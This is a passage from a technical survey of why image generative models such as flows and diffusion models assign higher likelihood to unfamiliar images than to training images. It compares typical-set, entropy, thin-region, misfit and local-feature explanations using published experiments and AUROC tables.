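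The choice of cutoff $\tau$ matters. Kamkari and colleagues separately estimated the average dimension of the training data from how training images differ from their nearest neighbours. They then adjusted $\tau$ until the model's average estimate over 80 random training images matched. This procedure, which uses no unfamiliar images, raised the AUROC for the CIFAR-10 flow tested on SVHN from 0.730, with a fixed cutoff of $10^{-10}$, to 0.936. On artificial data with 800 coordinates and known dimensions between 50 and 200, the estimates settled at the right values over a range of cutoffs.

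Estimates for real images are less reliable. Kamkari and colleagues acknowledge that their method for diffusion models gives very different values from established estimators, and suggest that it works because detection depends only on how the values rank. A newer estimator, FLIPD, uses the rate at which the log-density changes as one adds noise. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025) note in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* that the original proof of FLIPD's correctness assumed that the data lie on flat surfaces, which is highly unrealistic for images.

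### A detector with two thresholds

The detector accepts an input only if its likelihood and its estimated dimension are both high compared with familiar data. Like the old rule, it flags inputs with low likelihood as unfamiliar. It also flags inputs with high likelihood but low dimension, which the old rule would accept. The table gives the AUROC for flows.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood alone | Dimension alone | Both |
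|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.014 | 0.987 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |

Diffusion models gave similar results, with AUROCs of 0.944 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.912 for FashionMNIST against MNIST. The method also distinguished models' own samples from unfamiliar images, raising the AUROC from 0.014 to 0.950 for the CIFAR-10 flow's samples against SVHN. With the same flow, subtracting compressed file size gave an AUROC of 0.835 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and only 0.771 with the two datasets swapped.

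The last column somewhat overstates how well the detector would work in practice. With two thresholds, many different pairs produce the same false positive rate, and Kamkari and colleagues report the result for the best pair at each rate. Finding that pair requires examples of the unfamiliar images. In all four rows, the combined score equals the better of the two single scores, as if someone had known in advance which one to trust. An operator who didn't know this would have to set both thresholds from familiar data and accept false alarms from each. The separate scores are still strong enough that this rule should catch most of the unfamiliar images in these four cases.

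The method does much worse on other pairs of datasets. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the combined AUROC was 0.655 for faces, 0.562 for CIFAR-100 and 0.491 for TinyImageNet. For one trained on FashionMNIST, it was 0.596 for EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits. These collections are presumably too close to the training data in complexity for the dimension to separate them. A normalized autoencoder, a type of model designed to detect unfamiliar data, did better on faces, with an AUROC of 0.887. The method's results also depend on the type of model it is applied to. With models trained on faces, it detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.949 for the flow but only 0.747 for the diffusion model.

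A high dimension can also be a warning sign. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the same measure to faulty generated images, such as hands with the wrong number of fingers, and finds that their dimension is too high. The two-threshold rule would not flag an image for having a high dimension.

The geometric account does not explain why a model trained on animals and vehicles should put any density on house numbers rather than on the many other thin regions it could favour. To explain this, Kamkari and colleagues draw on earlier work suggesting that convolutional flows respond mainly to fine local detail and to correlations between neighbouring pixels, which house numbers share with other photographs.

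## The misfit view: the model has learned the wrong things

The thin-region account explains how a CIFAR-10 model can give house numbers a high density without ever generating one. On the misfit view, that density is an error in the trained model. A correct model of CIFAR-10 would give house numbers no density, so rejecting low-likelihood inputs is a sound rule. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath make the general argument, and other researchers have studied what the models learn instead.

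### No house number belongs in CIFAR-10

The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs with non-zero probability or density. Every picture in CIFAR-10 shows an animal or a vehicle, and Zhang and colleagues think it's reasonable to assume that the same source would never produce a house number like those in SVHN. If so, the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN don't overlap, the true likelihood of a house number under the CIFAR-10 distribution is zero, and any higher likelihood from a model is an estimation error. A perfect model would then separate the two datasets with an AUROC of 1.

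The argument also limits what a change of coordinates can do. Le Lan and Dinh showed that changing coordinates can re-rank densities arbitrarily, but the change multiplies each density by a positive factor, so a density of zero stays zero. Under a perfect model, therefore, no change of coordinates could rank a house number above a photograph.

Zhang and colleagues concede that their assumption is untestable. It also has to hold exactly. If the source produced a house number even once in an astronomical number of pictures, house numbers might take up so little volume that their true density was high, and the typical-set view would be right.

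### The case against typicality

The typical-set view holds only if the supports overlap, because it treats house numbers as images that have high likelihood under the CIFAR-10 distribution but almost never turn up. If the supports overlap, some images could have come from either source, and no test can separate the two perfectly. Zhang and colleagues find such overlap implausible for house numbers and photographs. This objection is rather weak, because the unavoidable error may be tiny. If the CIFAR-10 source produced a house number once in $10^{50}$ pictures, a rule that flagged every house number would raise a false alarm only that often.

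Overlap also means that a wrong model can detect unfamiliar inputs better than a perfect one. Let $p$ be the density of the familiar data and $q$ that of the unfamiliar data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best possible score for telling the two apart is the ratio $p/q$. A model with a density proportional to $p/q$ therefore detects unfamiliar inputs better than a perfect model of $p$ whenever the two models rank inputs differently.

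*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives a simple example in which the familiar data come from a Gaussian centred at 0 and the unfamiliar data from one centred at 2, both with a variance of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data has an AUROC of about 0.855, because it assigns low likelihood to values far below 0 even though they almost certainly come from the familiar data. Moving the model's centre to −3 makes it fit the data much worse but raises the AUROC to about 0.921, the highest any score can achieve here.

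Zhang and colleagues take this consequence as a reason to doubt that the supports overlap. The 2025 paper accepts the consequence and concludes that density is the wrong thing to compute, because the question is whether an input is more likely to have come from another source. Both papers use the same mathematics, so it can't show which is right.

Their last objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, we can replace one string in the typical set, say 60 heads followed by 40 tails, with the all-heads string. The new set is the same size but slightly more probable, because the all-heads string is more likely than the one it replaced. If a set qualifies by being small and highly probable, the new set qualifies better than the original.

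A stronger objection is that people distrust 100 heads in a row because they can imagine another process that would produce them, such as a two-headed coin, and not because of any property of the typical set. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the typicality test's success to model error. If a model wrongly gives some unfamiliar images very high scores, a test that flags unusually high scores will catch them, whatever the true distribution looks like.

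### How little error it takes

Models trained on CIFAR-10 generate plausible pictures and score well on new photographs. Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show that a model can do this well and still be badly wrong about unfamiliar inputs. In the example, the familiar data are a million equally probable items, and another 10,000 unfamiliar items have a true probability of zero. A model that moves 1% of its probability from the familiar items to the unfamiliar ones gives each unfamiliar item a probability of $10^{-6}$ and each familiar item $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$, so every unfamiliar item scores higher than every familiar one. Yet the familiar items' average negative log-likelihood rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8255 nats, and 99% of the model's samples are still correct. With only 100 unfamiliar items, moving 0.01% is enough for each to match the probability that the familiar items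 started with. The example uses ordinary probabilities, so the failure doesn't depend on densities.

The 2018 Glow results allow a similar calculation for real images. An average house number took about 1,020 more bits under the model trained on CIFAR-10 than under the one trained on SVHN. Suppose a perfect model of CIFAR-10, which gives house numbers no density, were mixed with the SVHN model, and the SVHN model had a weight of $2^{-1020}$, or roughly $10^{-307}$. House numbers would then score as well on average as they did under the real CIFAR-10 model. The photographs' scores would worsen by far less than anyone could measure, and in practice the mixture would never generate a house number. Even with a weight of about $10^{-1300}$, house numbers would score as well as the photographs did under the real model.

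The two views therefore disagree about whether the CIFAR-10 source ever produces images of house numbers. On the typical-set view, it does so with a very small probability. On the misfit view, the true probability is zero, and the model has mistakenly assigned a small one. No collection of photographs could be large enough to show which view is right.

### Why training leaves the error in place

Maximum likelihood minimizes a divergence that becomes infinite if the model gives zero density to a region where data occur. But putting a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability where no data occur adds only $-\log(1-\varepsilon)$ to the divergence, which is about $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. Zhang and colleagues note that, with limited data, this asymmetry favours models that spread their probability too widely.

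Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, prove a more extreme version. For any bounded density, any finite training set and any finite set of other images, there is a second density that has the same value at every training image and an arbitrarily high value at the others. The second density matches the original inside tiny balls around the training images, small enough to hold at most half of the probability, and puts the rest in tiny balls around the other images. The two densities therefore score the same on the training objective. Testing on new photographs from the same source could distinguish them, since the second density gives those photographs zero, but it could not reveal an error as small as the one in the Glow calculation.

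The model's *inductive bias*, meaning the assumptions built into its architecture and training procedure, fills the gap. The same architectures can do much better with a different training objective. Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST normally and got an AUROC of 0.097 against MNIST. They then changed the objective so that it also pushed down the likelihood of MNIST digits. The AUROC rose to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of new clothing images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562 nats. The architecture could therefore represent a model that separated the two datasets and was nearly as good at clothing, but ordinary training didn't find it.

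Kirichenko and colleagues obtained the same result with flows, but the fix didn't extend to other data. A flow trained to give CIFAR-10 high likelihoods and faces low ones still gave house numbers about the same likelihoods as CIFAR-10. When house numbers replaced faces in training, the flow gave faces about the same likelihoods as CIFAR-10.

### Guessing pixels from their neighbours

To find out what flows learn by default, Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside Glow and Real NVP. Both are built mainly from *coupling layers*. Each layer splits its input into two parts, leaves $x_{\text{id}}$ unchanged, and uses it to shift and scale $x_{\text{change}}$:

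$$y_{\text{change}} = \left(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\right)\odot \exp\left(s(x_{\text{id}})\right)$$

A neural network computes the shifts $t$ and the log-scales $s$, and $\odot$ means multiplication value by value. The layer adds the sum of its log-scales to the flow's stretching term, so larger scales raise the score. But they also lower it by pushing the noise vector away from the centre of the Gaussian, unless the shift has already brought the values close to zero, which requires $-t$ to be a good prediction of $x_{\text{change}}$. If the predictions are typically off by 0.1, the layer can stretch the errors tenfold and gain about 2.3 nats per value. If they are off by 0.01, the gain is 4.6 nats. An image of any subject therefore scores well when the flow can predict the hidden pixels from the visible ones.

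In Real NVP, some layers hide pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. A flow trained on clothing easily predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits, because a pixel surrounded by black is nearly always black. The scales it applied to hidden pixels were largest in plain backgrounds and big patches of one colour. This gives a mechanism for the high scores of simple images, which Serrà and colleagues had measured but not explained.

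Kirichenko and colleagues then hid the top or bottom half of the image instead. A network trained only on clothing can't infer one half of a digit from the other, and the first layer predicted the hidden halves poorly. But the second and third layers reconstructed them almost perfectly. The first layer had encoded information about one half in the other, and the next layer decoded it. The paper calls this *coupling layer co-adaptation*.

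They tried two changes to block these shortcuts. One hides quarters of the image in a pattern that makes information pass through several layers before it can affect the part it came from. The other adds a bottleneck, so the network inside each layer has to pass information through a small number of values. On FashionMNIST, both changes gave clothing a higher likelihood than digits on average. With a bottleneck of 10 or 50 values, the gap was wide and the likelihood of clothing hardly changed. For flows trained on faces, both changes helped, but house numbers still scored slightly higher than faces. Intervening on a suspected cause gives better evidence than a correlation, but the results for faces show that either the shortcuts were not the whole cause or the changes did not fully block them.

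The flow does learn something about objects. Kirichenko and colleagues took a Real NVP flow trained on faces, mapped other pictures to noise, and resampled the noise in a small central square. When they mapped the result back to an image, the flow had kept the surroundings and put a face in the square, even in pictures of house numbers. The flow's knowledge of faces evidently affects what it generates much more than the likelihood it assigns.

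They then trained Real NVP on image features instead of pixels. EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, produced 1,792 features for each image. The table gives the AUROC.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Pixels | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, report that a diffusion model's likelihoods can detect unfamiliar inputs as well as leading detectors do when the model works on the features of a pretrained encoder. These features have more than half as many dimensions as the images, so high dimension alone can't explain the failures on pixels. Ding and colleagues conclude that likelihood is not inherently flawed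 and attribute its failures to the properties of image space. But the encoder has already learned which differences between pictures matter, and a model trained only on raw CIFAR-10 pixels has no such help.

### What all photographs share

Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, reached a similar diagnosis by comparing models' scores. They argue that a convolutional model trained on any set of photographs learns the local regularities of photographs in general, such as smooth patches, and that these dominate the likelihood. Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset ranked test images almost identically, with rank correlations above 0.96 for every pair of models.

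A very crude score ranked images much as Glow did. Schirrmeister and colleagues measured how far each pixel differed from the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood and added up the log-probabilities of those differences. The total had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihoods. For a small Glow limited to 8 × 8 patches, the correlation was more than 0.95.

They also split images into the strengths of their spatial frequencies, which capture texture and smoothness, and the phases, which mostly determine the recognizable shapes. They then made hybrids by combining the strengths from one image with the phases from another, so each hybrid looked mainly like the second image. The hybrids' likelihoods had a correlation above 0.8 with those of the images that supplied the strengths, and below 0.05 with those of the images they resembled.

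Architecture also affects how well likelihood identifies unfamiliar inputs. A Glow trained on FashionMNIST with fully connected layers instead of convolutions fitted the data much worse (4.8 bits per dimension, compared with 2.9), but it was much better at detecting MNIST images as unfamiliar (an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.15).

If the problem comes from features that all photographs share, dividing the main model's likelihood by the likelihood from a model of photographs in general should remove it. Schirrmeister and colleagues used models trained on 80 Million Tiny Images as the reference. The table gives the AUROC when the main model is a Glow. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

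| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | PNG as reference | General Glow | General PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The general Glow separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN much better than the general image model that Osada and colleagues used. PixelCNN++ (last column) fits the CIFAR photographs far better than Glow does but improves less on the house numbers, so dividing by its likelihood penalizes the familiar images. A Glow reference avoids this because it has the same biases as the main model, so they cancel.

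Glow also allows a remedy without a second model, because it processes an image at three scales and its log-likelihood adds up one contribution from each. The first two scales dominate the total and hold mostly local detail. When Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the first two scales of one image with the last scale of another, the last scale determined which object appeared. The model had therefore learned information about objects, but this information had little effect on the full likelihood. Scoring images by the last scale alone raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.088 to 0.929, though the AUROC against CIFAR-100 reached only 0.600.

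### Noise of the wrong shape

A misfit can also come from the simple distribution at the base of the model. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (Song, Song and Ermon, 2019) illustrates this by fitting a single Gaussian to data with two narrow peaks, at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best fit is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of about 1. Its density is therefore highest at 0, where there are no data and which is ten of the peaks' standard deviations away from either peak.

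Flows and VAEs are more flexible than this, but most still start from a single Gaussian, called the *prior*. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, argue that this suits clustered data badly, because a continuous map can't split a single Gaussian into separate pieces, so some density must remain between the clusters. They trained a flow on two clusters in the plane and scored points from the gap. With a single Gaussian prior, the average log-likelihood was −3.25 for the data and −4.87 for the gap points. With a two-peaked prior, the average for the gap points fell to −40.11.

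The same change helped with images of trousers and sneakers from FashionMNIST. Under Glow, the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits rose from 1,372 to 2,680, making them much less likely than the clothing. But the researchers had to assign each class to a hump in advance. Even a single class of CIFAR-10 was too varied, so they used one cluster from each of two classes, but the effect on Glow was still limited. The prior contributes to the problem, but changing it has not solved the problem for varied photographs.

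### Is the misfit view enough?

Nobody can measure the misfit directly, which is a problem for this view. Comparing a model with the true distribution requires the entropy of the data. Song and colleagues point out that this is unknown, so nobody can check whether the divergence has reached zero. Likelihood on new photographs is a poor substitute. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that, among Real NVP models of several sizes trained on faces, a better fit to new faces did not reliably improve detection of CIFAR-10 images. With a mixture of Gaussians fitted to ImageNet features, detection improved steadily as the researchers made the fit worse. Supporters of the misfit view can reply that these tests measure fit only where there are data, and that the errors lie elsewhere. That is a fair reply, but it means the only measure of those errors is the failures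 that the view is meant to explain.

Another difficulty is that the mechanism Kirichenko and colleagues describe belongs to coupling layers, and they only hypothesize that it extends to other flows. Lu and colleagues found a similar preference for simple images in iGPT, which has neither coupling layers nor convolutions. Its ranking of CIFAR-10 test images correlated at 0.75 with PixelCNN++'s. iGPT's rankings before and after training were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so the preference isn't built into the untrained network. Lu and colleagues also retrained iGPT, PixelCNN++ and Glow on only the lowest-scoring tenth of CIFAR-10, which contains the most cluttered pictures, and the new rankings still had correlations of at least 0.80 with the originals. That supports the claim that the scores reflect something other than the training distribution, but Lu and colleagues regard its cause as an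 open problem.

The rival accounts also require some misfit. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, who favour the entropy explanation, acknowledge this, since a perfect model would not give house numbers finite scores if the supports don't overlap. Kamkari and colleagues assume from the start that the supports are separate, because detection would otherwise be ill-posed. On that assumption, the model's high density over the thin regions they describe is itself an error.

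## Where the explanations part, and what the experiments show

Several of these explanations can all be true at once because they answer different questions. For example, a CIFAR-10 model may give a house number a high score. Entropy explains that this happens when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the familiar ones. Local features explain why house numbers in particular score highly, since they share smooth patches and edges with photographs. Thin regions explain how the model can score house numbers highly and never generate one.

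Kamkari and colleagues describe their thin-region account as complementary to the work on local features, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem call the misfit view complementary to their own. The argument about coordinates is compatible with all of these, because it shows only that density is not guaranteed to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

Other combinations of explanations conflict. The typical-set and misfit views contradict each other about what a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would do. The entropy and local-features accounts can both be partly right, but they lead to different predictions about a model with no preference for local detail. Researchers also disagree about whether fitting the training data more closely makes a model a better detector.

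### Would a perfect model still fail?

On the typical-set view, a perfect model would on average score house numbers above photographs, and the entropy account allows the same, but on the misfit view it would not. The answer depends on whether the supports overlap, and is extremely sensitive to how much they do. The earlier calculation with Glow puts the tipping point at roughly one house number in $10^{1300}$ pictures. If the true share were one in $10^{1000}$, a perfect model would give house numbers the higher average score.

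A finite collection of pictures can only put an upper limit on that share. If the true share is $\pi$, the chance of drawing $n$ pictures from the source and finding no house number is $(1-\pi)^n$, which falls below 5% only when $\pi$ exceeds about $3/n$. Finding none in a billion pictures would therefore rule out shares above about three in a billion, but not smaller ones.

The source has no exact definition either. If it means pictures of the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, house numbers have probability zero. If it means any picture that the people who assembled CIFAR-10 might have let through, house numbers could have a probability above zero, because someone could include one by mistake. Part of this dispute is therefore about how to define the source, and more data would not settle that part.

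Experiments can show what is possible when the true distribution is known. One way to know it is to treat a trained model as the source of the data, since the model is then a perfect model of its own samples. Kamkari and colleagues trained a flow on CIFAR-10 that nearly always assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to its own samples. So a perfect model can fail almost completely at detecting unfamiliar images by their likelihood, even when its source produces pictures that look roughly like CIFAR-10. But a flow gives every image a positive density, so its distribution necessarily overlaps with that of the house numbers. On the misfit view, distributions of real photographs don't overlap in this way.

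There is also evidence that a trained model can fail where a perfect one would not. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* includes a test with two Gaussians that have different means but the same entropy. A perfect model must give the unfamiliar Gaussian a lower average score, because the entropies cancel and leave only the mismatch between the distributions. But with some activation functions, the AUROC of two kinds of flow moved towards 0.5 as the number of dimensions grew. The flows became worse at separating the two Gaussians, which the true density does separate, though they did not score the unfamiliar data higher.

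Researchers could run a more realistic test by training the usual models on scenes drawn by a graphics program. The program would build each scene from random choices that never include a digit, so house numbers would have a true probability of exactly zero. If the models still scored house numbers higher than new scenes from the program, misfit alone would be enough to produce the effect. That would not prove that misfit is the cause for photographs, where the true probability is unknown.

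### Data or architecture?

Both the data and the model matter. Swapping CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the training and test sets removes the problem without any change to the architecture. With the data held fixed, the flow trained on FashionMNIST scored Omniglot characters far above clothing, while the diffusion model scored clothing higher. People disagree about whether the data or the model matters more in the standard cases.

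Very different models tend to agree on which images are more likely, which may mean that the cause lies in the data. Lu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the scores that a diffusion model and PixelCNN++ gave to CIFAR-10 test images. Glow, PixelCNN++ and iGPT all gave their lowest score to the same training image. I-JEPA learns image features without labels and was not built to estimate density, but Lu and colleagues derived a density from how much the network stretches space around each image. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.49 with iGPT's.

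But the rankings barely changed when Lu and colleagues retrained models on only the most cluttered pictures, so accurate estimates of CIFAR-10's true density are unlikely to explain why different models rank images similarly. Many networks seem to acquire the same ranking tendency in training, whatever images they train on.

The preference has exceptions. DINOv2, another network that learns features without labels, ranked the CIFAR-10 images in an order almost unrelated to those of the diffusion model, PixelCNN++ and iGPT (correlations between −0.07 and −0.02). Lu and colleagues suspect that greatly enlarging the small images caused the mismatch, since DINOv2's ranking of larger ImageNet images correlated moderately with those of I-JEPA and the diffusion model (0.54 to 0.57). This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

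Changing the type of model can also remove the effect. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point to *injective flows*, which map lower-dimensional noise into the space of images, so all their density lies on a lower-dimensional surface. When trained on FashionMNIST, these flows correctly gave MNIST digits lower likelihoods than FashionMNIST images. The split into entropy and mismatch doesn't apply directly to such a density, and they conjecture that this makes the flows less sensitive to entropy.

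### Why tables of numbers rarely show the effect

Experiments on tabular data, such as sensor readings or medical records, change both the type of data and the architecture at once. In the tabular study, the researchers trained a flow called NICE on half of the normal rows in each of 47 datasets, then tested whether it gave lower likelihoods to the anomalies than to the remaining normal rows. They compared it with 13 other detectors.

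They also proposed a definition of the effect, since a low AUROC might only mean that a dataset is hard. Let $A_0$ be the AUROC from likelihood and $A_1,\dots,A_k$ those of the rival detectors. The result counts as counterintuitive if

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{A_i > A_0\} > \beta \quad\text{and}\quad \min_{i:\,A_i>A_0}(A_i-A_0) > \gamma$$

The definition requires most rivals to do better, each by a large margin. The researchers tried values of $\beta$ from 8/13 to 12/13 and of $\gamma$ from 0.3 to 0.6, and none of the 47 datasets met the definition at any setting.

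That result is weaker than it sounds, because the flow isn't counted as failing if even one rival beats it by only a tiny margin. On the yeast dataset, the flow's AUROC was 0.465, which means it rated a random anomaly as more normal than a random normal row slightly more than half the time. Seven rivals did better, but one of them led by only 0.0002, so yeast didn't count as a failure.

The plain likelihood scores are better evidence. The flow's AUROC fell below 0.5 only on Yeast, where eight of the 13 competing methods also fell below 0.5. No competing method beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any dataset, whereas a detector with an AUROC above 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN beats Glow's likelihood by more than 0.8. The flow also had the highest average AUROC, at 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the best competing method. The researchers chose each method's settings by its average on these same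 datasets, so the absolute scores are somewhat optimistic, but every method had that advantage. Plain likelihood also beat the typicality test on average, which makes sense if few anomalies have unusually high likelihood.

The study offers two reasons for the difference from images. One is that tables have fewer dimensions, usually under 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the entropy gap favours the unfamiliar data by a similar amount in each dimension, the total advantage grows with the number of dimensions. To test this, the researchers reduced images to a smaller number of nearly independent components and trained a fully connected Real NVP on them. The table gives the AUROC.

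| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |

Using fewer dimensions weakened the effect but did not reverse it. Even with 30 components, about as many as an ordinary table has columns, house numbers still tended to score higher. So low dimension can only be part of the reason.

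The effect persisted even though the flow had no convolutions and its inputs were no longer pixels, whose values could be predicted from their neighbours. This favours entropy over local features as the main cause, although Real NVP still has the coupling layers that Kirichenko and colleagues blame. The evidence from fully connected flows is mixed, since the masked autoregressive flows that Just and Ghosal trained separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN perfectly.

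The other proposed reason is that columns in a table depend on one another less than pixels do. The researchers measured this by dividing a dataset's intrinsic dimension by its number of values per example. The ratio was at most 2% for four image collections and between 39% and 81% for four tables listed as examples. Of the 28 datasets on which the flow did not finish in the top two, 75% had a ratio below 40%. That is weak evidence on its own, because the 19 datasets on which the flow did well might have similar ratios.

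The same measurements give the thin-region account some support. Two standard estimators both give SVHN a lower intrinsic dimension than CIFAR-10. One puts SVHN at 19 and CIFAR-10 at 26, and the other puts them at 7 and 11. Guth and colleagues also found that the dimension around an image varies greatly with its content. Around some images, however, the density spread out in every direction, so thin surfaces can't describe all photographs.

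Entropy may explain more simply why the effect is rare in tabular data. Images of house numbers are simpler than photographs, but faults and frauds may well be at least as varied as normal records. If so, the entropy account predicts no reversal at any dimension. Comparing the entropy of the anomalies with that of the normal rows would test this.

Shuffling the pixels of every image, familiar and unfamiliar, by one fixed random rule would separate the effect of entropy from that of local features. The entropies, the supports and the scores of a perfect model would all stay the same, because the shuffle only relabels positions. A convolutional model, however, would lose the neighbouring pixels it relies on. If house numbers still scored higher than photographs by a similar margin after retraining, local features could not be the main cause. If the advantage disappeared, entropy alone could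 not explain the original result.

### Does a closer fit help?

Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in which a less accurate model detected unfamiliar images better than the true distribution did. They treated a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution, trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples for 50 passes through the data, and used both to detect celebrity faces. The second model fitted new samples worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45 for the true model, but had a higher AUROC, 0.98 compared with 0.96. Its errors lowered the likelihood of both the samples and the faces, but lowered that of the faces more.

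This confirms what the Neyman–Pearson lemma allows, but the gain is small and concerns faces, which already scored lower than the familiar samples. The result doesn't show that a poorly trained model would detect house numbers, which scored higher than photographs throughout training in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiments.

Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, argue more broadly for stopping training early. Their one direct result for likelihood comes from a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on traffic signs. Its AUROC was 0.631 after 50 epochs, which is weak, and 0.550 after the full 250, which is barely better than chance. They attribute the decline to growing overlap between the supports, but the supports of the two datasets do not change as a model trains. They measured the overlap between two distributions of scores.

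Most of their results use the size of the gradient in each layer, as Dauncey and colleagues did. For single colour images, the partly trained model did better than the fully trained one in 16 of 20 comparisons, but by more than 0.01 in only seven of them. The clearest gains came from a model trained on house numbers, whose AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.977 after 10 epochs and 0.924 at the end of training. Early stopping sometimes made detection worse. A model trained on ImageNet detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.895 after 40 epochs and 0.999 when fully trained.

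These comparisons favour the immature models, because Montazeran and Köthe saved models at ten points during training and reported different ones for different datasets. An operator would have to pick the stopping point without seeing the unfamiliar images. Still, the results show that this score often doesn't require full training, which saves computation.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports a cleaner test, in which detection improved as the researchers worsened the fit of a mixture of Gaussians, one per class, to ImageNet features. They worsened it by shrinking the measured correlations between features toward zero in steps. The results for the Real NVP models of faces were less regular. The worst-fitting models detected CIFAR-10 images poorly, but improving the fit past a certain point made detection worse.

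The tabular study supports the same conclusion. NICE had better average scores than the more flexible Real NVP, and it beat masked autoregressive flows on five of the seven datasets where those flows trained stably.

Progress in image generation has not removed the problem either. The "wrong questions" paper tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, scoring each image by an approximation to a bound on its likelihood. The model did reasonably well at detecting photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals, but failed badly on close-up pictures of textures. It could often restore noisy textures accurately, although it had never trained on them. That fits the local-features account, in which skill at fine detail carries over to images of almost anything.

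The paper's general explanation is that identifying an unfamiliar input requires comparing its likelihood under the familiar and unfamiliar sources, but a density model of the familiar data gives only the first. Improving that model doesn't provide the likelihood under the unfamiliar source.

A density can also accurately reflect differences that are irrelevant to detecting unfamiliar inputs. Suppose half the pictures in a collection show dogs of 1,000 breeds and the other half show cats of 10 breeds. A model that learns the frequency of every breed will assign a typical dog 100 times less likelihood than a typical cat, which doesn't help detect pictures of cars. The paper recommends modelling only the attributes that separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but notes that someone has to choose them.

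Whether a point is typical also depends on which statistic we choose. The centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian has an unusual length, because samples lie far from it, but the average of its coordinates is ordinary, because that average is close to zero for samples too.

Advocates of the misfit view can accept all of this, since their claim concerns only a perfect model. Their best evidence is the PixelCNN++ that Zhang and colleagues retrained to assign lower likelihood to digits. The retraining completely changed detection but hardly changed the measured fit.

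To learn whether early stopping or a looser fit is worth using, researchers would need to choose the stopping point using one set of unfamiliar datasets and test it on others. With enough training scenes from the graphics program, they could also see whether detection improves as the fit approaches the true distribution, or whether errors on digits persist even at the closest fit they can reach.

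### The views side by side

| View | Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical set | Unfamiliar images can have high true density, but too little mass to be sampled | Models score house numbers above their own samples; batch tests catch house numbers | High-contrast house numbers pass the test; densities of real images vary enormously |
| Entropy | Simpler data score higher, and only in one direction | Swapping the datasets removes the effect; faint noise cancels the advantage | Networks trained on cluttered pictures still prefer plain ones |
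| Coordinates | Rankings depend on how one records the data | Converting colours shifts scores by up to 1.76 bits per dimension | Gives no reason for simple images to win in ordinary pixels |
| Thin regions | High-scoring unfamiliar images vary in few directions | Estimated dimension separates CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.936 | Weak on faces and CIFAR-100; some photographs vary in every direction |
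| Misfit | A perfect model would reject house numbers | A changed objective fixes detection of digits with little loss of fit | Separate supports are untestable; closer fits often fail to help |
| Local features | Blocking shortcuts between pixels reduces the effect | Altered coupling layers rank clothing above digits | The effect survives in iGPT and in a fully connected flow without pixels |

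## From images to text: which explanations carry over

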